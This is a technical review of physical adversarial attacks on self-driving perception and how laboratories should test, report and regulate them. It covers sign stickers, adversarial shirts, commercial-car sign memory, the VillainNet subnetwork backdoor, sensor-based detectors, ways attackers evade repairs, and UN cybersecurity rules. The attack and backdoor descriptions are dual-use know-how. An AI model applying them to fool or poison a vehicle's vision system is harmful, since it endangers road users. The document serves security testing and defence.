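In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much these stages matter. They printed stop signs with adversarial patterns, filmed them beside a real road with a phone, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers, and deleted some of its sign detections to match the measured rates. They tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 km/h. They counted an attack as successful if the car crossed the stop line.

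None of the attacks made the car unsafe, although the most effective one had a 71.2% success rate against its detector. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames when it was 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign early enough for the car to stop.

The sticker also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2%. That figure is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres that detector missed the sign even without a sticker. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign is about 66%.

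Whether an attack causes violations also depends on the tracker and braking settings. At 56 km/h, one attack caused violations in half the runs with Autoware's tracker settings and braking at 3.4 m/s², but in none with braking at 6 m/s².

They then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. Against one detector, the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 56 km/h, but in only one of ten at 40 km/h, even after an extra adjustment. So an attack that fails against the whole system may only need a better design.

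Some older attacks do succeed without a redesign. One uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian from the detector. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of 90 simulated runs with the original shirt, though the published results include no ordinary shirt for comparison. Redesigning the shirt raised the collision rate to 82%. All these attacks used white-box access to the detectors, and none was tested on a real vehicle.

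Shen and colleagues had found a similar gap in simulation, using three stop-sign attacks and 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Two attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third did so only at 16 km/h, when it hid the sign for enough frames that the tracker dropped it. Low speed helped this attack, but high speed helped the redesigned attacks because a faster car must start braking farther away, where the sign looks small and is easier to hide. A laboratory should therefore test across the whole speed range.

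### Sign memory in commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, provides the best evidence on cars that people can buy. The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 with stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They designed the stickers on public detectors, using three published methods, without access to the cars' software. They drove each of 30 combinations three times, at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

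The attack had no effect in 28 combinations. The other two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the attacks on other academic models. Earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car. The two results are compatible because an attack that works on one model may not work on another.

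To find an explanation, the researchers then showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after 60 seconds. These cars store the sign with its position and delete it only after passing that point.

Such memory has opposite effects on hidden and false signs. Suppose that the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability f. Then

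chance of hiding a real sign = f^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

If f is 50% and m is 5, the attacker succeeds in hiding a real sign 3% of the time and in planting a false one 97% of the time. When the researchers applied this reasoning to measurements on six academic detectors, one attack method's success rate at hiding signs fell from 39% to 12%, while its success rate at planting false signs reached 64%. A laboratory should test false signs on cars, because the researchers did not try them on the four cars.

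Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The low test speed may also have contributed. A sign that becomes readable at 30 metres stays in view for about 13 seconds at 8 km/h but only two seconds at 56 km/h. If each memory period lasts one second and the attack succeeds in 90% of them, it hides the sign for the whole approach 25% of the time at the lower speed and 81% at the higher one. The slow runs may therefore understate the danger on the road.

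With only three runs per test, an attack that works half the time would also show no effect in one out of eight tests. The results do not show how any of the cars would have driven, because the tests measured only what the display showed.

### When a small error grows

A false sign needs to fool the camera only briefly if the car then remembers it. An error can also grow through the car's own movement. If an attack turns a car by one degree at 72 km/h, the car moves 0.7 metres sideways in two seconds. Its camera then sees the road from an unusual position, which may make the error keep growing.

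A test on recorded data cannot show whether a fooled component makes the car unsafe, because the next picture comes from the original drive whatever the software decides. *AD²* (2026) calls such open-loop tests insufficient and compares end-to-end driving programs in closed loop, with and without an attack. In the closed-loop Tallinn experiments, the smallest sideways position error caused more collisions than the larger ones. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which images shown on another vehicle gradually lead an end-to-end system to a destination the attacker chose. The researchers tried it in simulation and on a small physical car. The attack is meant to keep the driving looking normal, so a tester who counts only crashes would miss it.

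Closed-loop runs drift even without an attack, so *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in an unattacked run from that in the attacked one. An attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. This avoids counting a single noisy step as a success, without hiding a brief but serious deviation in a whole-run average.

### Coordinated pedestrians

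*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tests how long an error has to last before it affects the car. The researchers hid a pattern that looks like a stop sign to a detector inside a picture of a red camellia, and put the picture on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA. A shirt is smaller than a stop sign, so in some tests two pedestrians each wore half the picture and lined up to complete it from the camera's viewpoint. The researchers attacked Simlingo, a driving program that uses a language model. They ran each set-up ten times and counted a run as a success if the car stopped completely while reporting a stop sign.

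| Pedestrians and shirts | Standing still | Walking alongside the car |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the full pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, with half the pattern each | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two, with half the plain flower each | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Two, with ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Walking kept the shirts in view for longer, so the car slowed down before it reached the junction and was more likely to stop. The effect of movement is fairly clear. If movement made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as 5 to 0 would be about 3% under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The evidence that the hidden pattern had an effect is much weaker, as the same test gives 14% for the comparison with ordinary shirts and 65% for the comparison with the plain flower.

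Neither of the two component measures was a good guide to what the car did. On the substitute model used to design it, the pattern produced a false stop sign in 33% of cases, against 0.7% for the plain flower. In Simlingo's own reports with two walking pedestrians, the ratio of stop signs to pedestrians was higher for the flower (26) than for the pattern (14), yet the pattern caused more stops.

### A ladder of test environments

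A laboratory can start with cheap tests of a component and move on to expensive tests of the car. Each stage replaces a simulated part of the test with a real one.

| Rung | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the component fails at each distance | Any effect on driving |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors die out or grow, over many runs and in crashes | Real glare, printed colours, lenses and computer delays |
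| Hardware in the loop: the car's computer or sensors connected to a simulator | Delays, lost frames and overload on the real equipment | The real road and the car's full physical response |
| Vehicle in the loop: a real car in partly simulated surroundings | Steering, braking and handover around virtual traffic | Whether the sensors would react in the same way to a fully real scene |
| Track | The reaction of the whole car to the physical attack | Dense traffic, rare conditions and most crashes |

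*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that covers much of this ladder. Its top layer is a common interface for choosing attacks, its middle layer runs the CARLA scene, and its bottom layer passes the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It connects to the Apollo and OpenPilot driving systems, two laboratory robots and five commercial vehicles, including Teslas. A person can sit in a simulated cockpit or a real car and take over, while the platform records each takeover and the person's eye movements and brain activity. This is useful at Level 2, where the outcome depends partly on the driver. The paper shows how to connect the rungs, but it reports no attack success rates, so readers can't tell how well results from different rungs agree.

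The realism a simulation needs depends on the test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports engineers' explanation that a simulator good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. The camera and lighting matter most when testing a sticker on a sign. A laboratory test of an attack that delays messages needs the real computer but could use simple graphics.

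Small robots have real cameras and computers but cost little. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports attacks on two such robots, JetRacer and Yahboom, driving at 1 to 2 metres a second. Each attack was run ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and then eight under attack. The main measures were steering deviation, processing time and frame rate. On the Yahboom, false lane lines from a projector changed the steering by 0.27 on the robot's own scale without slowing the computer. Delaying or dropping frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but barely changed the steering.

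Most of these attacks required access to the robot's software. One that altered every third camera picture raised processing time by 3,360% because the robot's own computer was calculating the alterations, so a sticker would not cause this slowdown. The experiments also do not show harm, since a steering deviation is dangerous only if it takes the vehicle towards something it could hit.

### Checking that the simulator and the vehicle agree

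*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that do not occur in reality. Repeating only the worst simulated runs on the track catches false alarms but not false confidence, so a laboratory should also repeat some attacks that looked harmless in simulation.

Shen and colleagues compared one stop-sign attack in simulation with 20 real drives past a printed sign. The detection results had an average correlation of 0.75, ranging from 0.62 to 0.80, which they consider sufficient for this kind of attack. That means the simulation accounts for about 56% of the variation in the real results. Constant errors also do not affect the correlation. If the simulated detector found the sign 20 percentage points more often than the real one at every distance, the correlation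 would be perfect, but the simulated car might stop when the real one did not.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern that hid a 1:18 scale-model car from detectors in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. The pattern had worked better in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and the physical set-up. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real driving with simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop testing and mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to real sensor data. Mixed reality reproduced real failures best, which suggests that using real sensor input is worth the extra effort.

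A practical check has four parts:

1. Run the same approach in simulation and on the track, with and without the attack, at several speeds.
2. Compare the results stage by stage: detections at each distance, the moment braking begins, the braking rate and the final position. An outside laboratory may have only the last three.
3. Compare the spread between runs as well as the average.
4. Before each new track test, decide how far the result may differ from the simulator's prediction.

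The second step matters because errors can cancel out. A simulated car that detects the sign too early but brakes too gently may stop in the right place at 40 km/h and in the wrong place at 56 km/h. Agreement for one attack is also weak evidence of agreement for another, since a simulator may reproduce a printed sign well but glare badly.

### Reporting three separate rates

A test report should give a component rate, a system rate and a harm rate. The component rate is how often the attacked component gives a wrong output. The system rate is how often the car then does something it should not, such as crossing a stop line. The harm rate is how often somebody is hit, or comes closer to being hit than the safety criterion allows. Each rate needs its own number of trials and a comparison without the attack.

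In this invented example, a laboratory drives a car 20 times past a stop sign with stickers on it and 20 times past a clean one. It then simulates each recorded run in 50 traffic situations at the junction.

| Rate | With the sticker | Clean sign |
|---|---|---|
| Component: frames without a detection, 20 to 40 metres from the sign | 70% | 10% |
| System: runs in which the car crossed the stop line | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
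| Harm: simulated combinations that ended in a collision | 30 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Reporting "70% success" would be accurate for the detector but badly misleading about the car. The harm rate was 3%, but all 30 collisions came from the four runs in which the car crossed the line. Those runs covered 200 combinations, so their collision rate was 15%. The report should give both the 3% and the 15%, because an attacker who improves the sticker raises the first figure towards the second, and one who waits for heavy traffic could exceed 15%.

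The laboratory should never multiply the three rates, because the system rate already includes the detector's failures. If the laboratory cannot read the detector's output, it should leave the component rate blank instead of using a figure from a substitute model.

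## Judging the results, fixing the faults and testing again

Suppose that a laboratory drives a car past the false 30 km/h sign 30 times and the car never brakes hard. The true failure rate p could still be well above zero. Setting the chance of a clean result in n independent runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is known as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls it very accurate for large n. The exact formula is better for small n.

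| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row applies to the sticker tests on four commercial cars, where each combination had three runs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% means a clean result would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

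### What the bound leaves out

The runs are rarely independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat independence as an approximation at best, because one decision by a car's software affects the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence gained from a long record without failures. On a track, the cause may be differences between printed copies of a sign. A laboratory that makes 30 copies and uses each one ten times has 300 runs. But if each copy either always works or never does, the laboratory has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

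Pooling results from different attacks can also make a car look safer than it is. If a car passes 30 runs of each of 30 attacks, the 900 clean runs suggest an average failure rate of at most about 0.3%. But the average would be the same if one attack worked 9.5% of the time and the other 29 never did. An attacker would choose the one that works. Attackers also benefit from repetition. A roadside sign that fools a car model in 1% of passes has a 95% chance of fooling at least one of the next 300 cars of that model.

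More fundamentally, the bound covers only the attack that the laboratory tested. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes the proportion of random changes to an input that cause an error, which matters for reliability, from whether any harmful change exists, which matters for security. If one sticker pattern in a million is harmful, a test of 300 random patterns has a 99.97% chance of missing the harmful ones, but a search might find one in an afternoon. Even a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the same distinction in training, where adding random changes to the data makes a network better on average but leaves it with almost no resistance to the worst case.

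A justified claim is therefore narrow, such as "With 95% confidence, this sign makes this software version brake hard in fewer than 10% of runs, at 120 km/h, in daylight, on a dry road." An assessor should also check that the instruments would have recorded a failure. Similarly, when a drug trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

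### Coverage figures

Since nobody can list every driving situation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats the ODD as the boundary of what tests have to cover. The measured coverage depends on how developers count it. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) observe in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that developers usually count each factor separately or combine two or three at most.

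If a test suite varies six factors, such as speed, weather and type of road, with five values each, five tests can include every value once. Covering every pair of values takes 25 tests, and covering every combination takes 15,625. A laboratory could report 100% coverage for any of these suites, so the figure is meaningful only if the laboratory states what it counted. An attack that works only at dusk, on a wet road and behind a lorry depends on three factors, so a suite that covers every pair could miss it.

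Coverage of recorded traffic has a similar limit. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) collected more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from motorway recordings and reached 100% coverage under certain conditions. They do not establish how complete the recordings are. Ordinary recordings are also unlikely to contain attacks.

With internal access, a tester can measure how much of a neural network's internal activity the tests exercise. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure of this kind and found that it can fall when a tester adds tests. In their example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, which gives a coverage value of 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite is no less effective.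 They argue that a usable measure should never fall as tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. The grid of sensors and attack types meets all three conditions, but a cell counts as filled after one weak attack, just as it does after a thorough search.

### A backdoor that outside tests would probably miss

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor attack on supernets. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with training so that a network gives a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger. A supernet contains up to 10¹⁹ smaller networks that share their weights, and a vehicle could switch between them as conditions change. In a storm, for example, it might drive slowly and use a slower but more accurate network.

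An ordinary backdoor spreads through the shared weights. When the researchers planted one, it appeared in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, so checking any one of them would have revealed it. VillainNet instead confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork. During training, it rewards correct outputs from the other subnetworks, giving more weight to those that differ most from the target.

The researchers report success rates of about 99%, comparable to those of an ordinary backdoor. On traffic signs, where the trigger was a small red square, the rate in the target subnetwork ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the network and the target. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94% to 96%, so a routine accuracy test would show nothing unusual.

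A defender who has the supernet would need to sample 66 subnetworks on average to find one that reveals the backdoor, and 250 in the hardest case. These are expected numbers, and by the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding the backdoor takes about three times as many samples, or roughly 200 and 750.

An outside laboratory is much worse off because it cannot choose the subnetwork and does not know the trigger. If one run in 50 happens to use the right subnetwork and one sticker in 1,000 acts as a trigger, a suite of 300 runs would have a 0.6% chance of finding the backdoor.

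The threat to cars remains hypothetical. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes attackers taking control of a taxi and threatening its passengers, but the experiments used image classifiers and no vehicle. An attacker would also need a way into the development process, such as a shared pretrained network, an insider or malware on a training server. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports no known real incident of poisoned training data in vehicles. It considers a badly poisoned model unlikely to reach production because its performance would suffer, but a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact would not be detected that way.

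Evidence from inside the company would help far more than extra track runs:

- where the training data and any pretrained networks came from, and who could change them
- proof that the network in the car is the one the maker examined
- the rule that selects a subnetwork, and a log of which one was active in each run
- a bench on which the tester can select each subnetwork and scan it for backdoors.

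The maker can also reduce the testing needed by restricting the car to a few approved subnetworks. If the car may use only five, the tester has only five to examine, however many the supernet contains.

### Choosing a pass criterion

A laboratory has to set its pass criterion before it sees the results. Three common criteria each pass some dangerous cars and fail some acceptable ones.

| Criterion | A dangerous car that could pass | An acceptable car that could fail |
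|---|---|---|
| No collision | One that brakes hard when the test has no traffic behind | One hit by a vehicle that it could not have avoided even without the attack |
| Minimal risk condition reached | One that stops in its lane just beyond a bend | One that the attack does not affect, so it drives on safely |
| No worse than a competent human under the same attack | One blinded by a light that also blinds people | One that slows gently because of an infrared laser that a person would not notice |

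Cars A and B both reached a minimal risk condition on the empty track, but each caused a crash in some traffic situations. Comparing the attacked car with the same car unattacked, as in the four-step procedure, avoids much of this problem. A laboratory can also require that a car stop somewhere reasonably safe if it abandons its trip, and that it do at least as well as a person against attacks that would not fool a person, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

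Measuring how often human drivers fail takes many runs. If drivers in a simulator fail three times in 30 runs and the car fails six times in 30, the difference could be due to chance. If both had the same true failure rate, a gap at least that large would appear about 47% of the time.

In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) asked whether automated driving under attack can still outperform human drivers. They compared the two at SAE Levels 1 to 5 on ease of attack, response time, recovery time and ability to adapt. They argue that attacks become easier as the system takes over more tasks, but that highly automated cars may recover and adapt better. They think real attackers rarely have the model or the training data that many published attacks require, and that keeping a model secret is therefore the best protection until better defences exist. They also call a well-defined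 ODD a cornerstone of security.

The paper is a work in progress with no experiments and recommends a testbed to check its criteria. Nobody appears to have responded to it directly, but other work weakens two of its premises. Black-box attacks on driving systems need no access to the model, and the TIGARS analysts assumed that an attacker could buy the car and study it. The paper also leaves out poisoning because it expects car companies to produce and check their own data, but a pretrained network from elsewhere could contain VillainNet. The paper claims that people in Level 3 cars can take over once they notice an attack, but this fails if the car misreads a sign with high confidence while the person is reading a book.

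### Repairs and how attackers get round them

The right repair depends on where the failure began and on what the car did next.

| Repair | Example | How an attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check between sensors | Ignore a "car" that the camera detects on a road the lidar finds flat | Use an object that fools both sensors |
| Plausibility check | Question a 30 km/h limit where the surrounding traffic is doing 120 | Put the sign near roadworks, where a low limit is believable |
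| Attack detector | Recognise distorted pictures and begin a fallback | Change the distortion, or set off the alarm on purpose to stop the car |
| Limit on acting on text | Let a printed sign slow or stop the car, but never send it towards a person | Use a printed sign to stop the car |
| Smaller ODD | Lower the top speed, or exclude driving at night | Attack in the conditions that remain |

A cross-check between two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can make it brake by fooling just one. Requiring both to agree would let an attacker prevent braking by hiding a pedestrian from one sensor. The better rule may depend on speed and on how close the traffic behind is.

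Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest fix because it needs no new perception software. The weakness remains, but at 60 km/h the same mistake leaves more time to react and does less damage than at 100 km/h.

### AD²: attacks and a detector

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three camera attacks on two end-to-end driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. None of the attacks involved querying the programs or looking inside them. The first blurred the pictures, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second added coloured stripes to imitate electromagnetic interference, and the third digitally inserted ghost objects.

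The main measure was a driving score out of 100, calculated by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. Under continuous blur, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights, and its score fell from 100 to 0.13. Interfuser's score fell from 74.24 to 1.47. Blurring only every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36.

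These results show that the programs can fail badly, but are too limited to rank the attacks. All the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, and the paper gives a single score for each setting. In three of the 18 attacked settings, Interfuser scored 100, which was higher than its score with no attack. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation has some randomness.

The score also combines danger and delay. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser got stuck after 0.3% of the route and scored 0.26 with no collisions or violations, almost as low as the run with 11 collisions. Interfuser scored only 74.24 without an attack because its built-in safety controller made it drive slowly and stop unnecessarily until it ran out of time. But the researchers also credit that controller with limiting the damage from attacks.

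One detector compares the overlapping views of three cameras and checks each picture against the previous one. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. It needs no access to the driving program, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing system.

The test used the same three attacks as the training, in the same simulator on a different route, so it does not show whether the detector would catch other attacks. A sticker on a real sign would probably get past the detector, because the sign looks consistent from every camera and in every frame. Sahu and colleagues also left the car's response to an alarm, such as parking safely, for future work.

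### What false alarms cost

If a test produces no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% by the rule of three. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. To show a rate below one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a maker would need about 3,000 hours of normal driving without any.

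Attacks are rare, so most alarms may be false even with a good detector. If a car meets one attack every 100,000 hours and has one false alarm every 1,000 hours, about 99% of its alarms are false. Each false alarm may cause a needless stop on a motorway, and a safety driver or remote operator who gets many of them may start to ignore alarms.

The maker could require several consecutive alarms before the car reacts. This would filter out isolated errors, but also let through the blur on every eleventh frame, which never affects two frames in a row.

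Counting false alarms on the road is difficult too. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad explain that an analyst has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that recording the number of failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed dangers, so the log should include the type of each error.

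### Retesting against an attacker who knows about the repair

A retest that only repeats the original attack can show that the repair works against that attack. In the earlier example, a car crossed the stop line in four of 20 runs past a sign with a sticker. If the repair had done nothing and the true failure rate were 20%, a five-run retest would still show no failures 33% of the time, and a 20-run retest would show none only 1% of the time. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore good evidence of some improvement, but the new failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

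An attacker facing a repaired car will change the attack. Sahu and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew nothing of the detector. They think adapting the attack would be difficult, because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns in a noisy environment. But they cite earlier researchers who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, so a maker should test this assumption before relying on it.

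A fuller retest has five parts:

1. Repeat the original attack with enough runs to support the claim that the maker wants to make.
2. Tell the testers how the defence works and give them time to design attacks against it. For a detector, they would search for distortions that mislead the driving program without raising an alarm.
3. Include some attacks that the repair team has not seen, since engineers may tune a defence to the known ones.
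4. Repeat the rest of the suite. As the TIGARS experiment showed, retraining a network can introduce errors on inputs it used to handle correctly.
5. Drive normally, past genuine temporary signs and real roadworks, and count unnecessary reactions.

The second part usually needs the maker's cooperation. If the maker keeps the defence secret, the testers should at least have a larger query budget than before, and the report should state that they did not know how the defence worked. A system with an undisclosed defence may pass a black-box test only because the testers did not guess what the defence was.

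### Disclosing the findings

Details of a working attack could help an attacker as well as the maker, so the usual practice in computer security is to tell the maker privately first and agree on a publication date. The maker needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, including the software version, the attack materials, the recordings and the harm the laboratory expects. Many software researchers allow 90 days for a fix. A car maker may need longer if the faulty part comes from a supplier or owners have to visit a workshop.

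Other manufacturers may use the same component, so the laboratory should ask the supplier to warn them. If the attack needs only a printer and could kill somebody, owners may need advice before a repair is ready, such as avoiding the feature on certain roads. Any legal duty to report the fault also applies.

A published report can describe the type of attack, the conditions and the failure rates, but withhold the exact sticker pattern until most cars have the repair. Oygenblik and colleagues used public datasets, attacked no production system and planned to release their code so that others could develop defences. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a detector may help attackers design better attacks. That risk is smaller if the maker has already tested the defence against people who knew how it worked.

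## What regulators require and what a black-box test can show them

An approval authority decides whether a maker may sell a vehicle type, which is a much broader question than whether one false sign makes one car brake hard. Many of the regulations it applies come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body that adopted rules on vehicle cybersecurity in 2020 and voted for rules on ADS in June 2026. Under both sets of rules, the maker analyses its own vehicle and the authority checks the analysis. A laboratory that attacks cars from outside therefore needs to know where its results fit into that process.

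### Regulation 155: the company and the vehicle

UN Regulation 155 covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and light vehicles such as motorcycles, if they have at least one electronic control unit. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's consolidated text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a manufacturer to get a certificate for its organisation as well as approval for each vehicle type.

The certificate covers the maker's cybersecurity management system, which consists of its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. These must apply during development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the type goes out of use. The maker must show how it finds and rates risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers and watches for attacks on cars already on the road. It must also show that it will deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe".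 The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

For each vehicle type, the maker must then:

- carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk
- protect the vehicle against the risks it finds
- do "appropriate and sufficient" testing of the protections before approval
- give the vehicle ways to detect attacks and to log data for later analysis
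- report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether the protections still work.

The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle, alone or with the maker, to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. It tests a sample of the protections and concentrates on the risks that the maker rated high. If the maker left false signs out of its assessment or rated them low, the authority may never test them. A laboratory that starts from the car and its hazards can find such an omission.

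The regulation doesn't define "appropriate and sufficient", so authorities could set very different standards, even though countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must upload its methods and criteria to DETA, a secure UN database. Other authorities have 14 days to comment, and a WP.29 working party settles disputes over interpretation.

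### How far the threat annex covers deceived sensors

Annex 5 lists more than 60 examples of weaknesses and attacks, mostly on servers, messages, software updates, connectors and stored data. None mentions road signs, lane markings, projected pictures or neural networks. The table compares some of the attacks in a typical test suite with the closest entries in the annex.

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Protection the annex lists | How well it fits |
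|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Spoofed messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Well, if the receiver can authenticate the signals |
| Forged message from another vehicle | Malicious messages between vehicles | The same | Well against outsiders, but a genuine car can still send a mistaken warning |
| Laser aimed at lidar, or radio noise aimed at radar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The entry fits, but the protection does not, since the attacker never enters the car's computers |
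| Film or tape on a sensor | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Partly, since anyone can reach the outside of a parked car |
| Backdoor in a supplier's neural network | Software engineered to enable an attack | Follow best practice in development | Only in general terms |
| False or altered road sign | At most, information from an untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poorly, since an ordinary sign carries no digital signature |

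The annex gives a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor as its example of sensor manipulation. It also suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help against many attacks on perception. But this advice appears among the protections for stored vehicle data, next to threats such as falsified mileage.

The maker must also consider relevant risks outside the annex and find another protection if a listed one is insufficient. It is less clear what counts as a cybersecurity risk. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A maker could argue that a printed sign threatens no component, because the camera records the sign correctly. An authority could reply that the magnet does not damage the sensor's electronics either, yet the annex includes it. That reply is convincing for films, lasers and dazzling lights, which all act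 on a sensor, but the text supports either reading for a false sign.

An assessor should therefore ask where the maker has dealt with false signs, which could be in the risk assessment for Regulation 155 or in the safety case for the ADS. The team responsible for each document may have assumed that the other team had covered them.

Amendments have not settled the matter. A 2024 amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021) improved the explanations and examples for spoofing. In January 2026, the topics under discussion included remote operation of automated driving systems and the recognition of certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA*. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), a forum of EU cybersecurity authorities, identifies vehicle control and decision-making systems as particularly critical because attacks on them could kill people.

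### Regulation 156: changes to the software

UN Regulation 156 requires a similar certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must determine whether it affects any function an authority has approved. If it does, the maker may need an extension of the approval. An identifier called the RXSWIN links the approved functions to the software that performs them. The car must accept only authentic updates and remain safe if an installation fails.

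A black-box report should record the software version and, if the car displays it, the RXSWIN. Without this record, readers can't tell whether the result still applies after an update. Regulation 155 separately requires the maker to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority can then ask for another test report.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in October 2026. Authorities would audit how a maker handles its data, models and changes. They would not require special AI tests or a new approval for each neural network update. This would let makers repair weaknesses sooner. But retraining can introduce errors, as it did in the TIGARS experiment, and auditors would not find them unless the maker's process included a retest.

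### The two UN instruments of 2026

WP.29 produced two versions of its ADS rules, with closely matched technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139) falls under a 1998 agreement that lets each country decide how to bring the rules into its own law. Regulation 185 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval, and countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals.

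GTR 26 is already established. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that 12 parties voted for it on 24 June 2026, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. WP.29 also voted for Regulation 185, but countries have until 30 January 2027 to object. Unless enough object to block it, the regulation will enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

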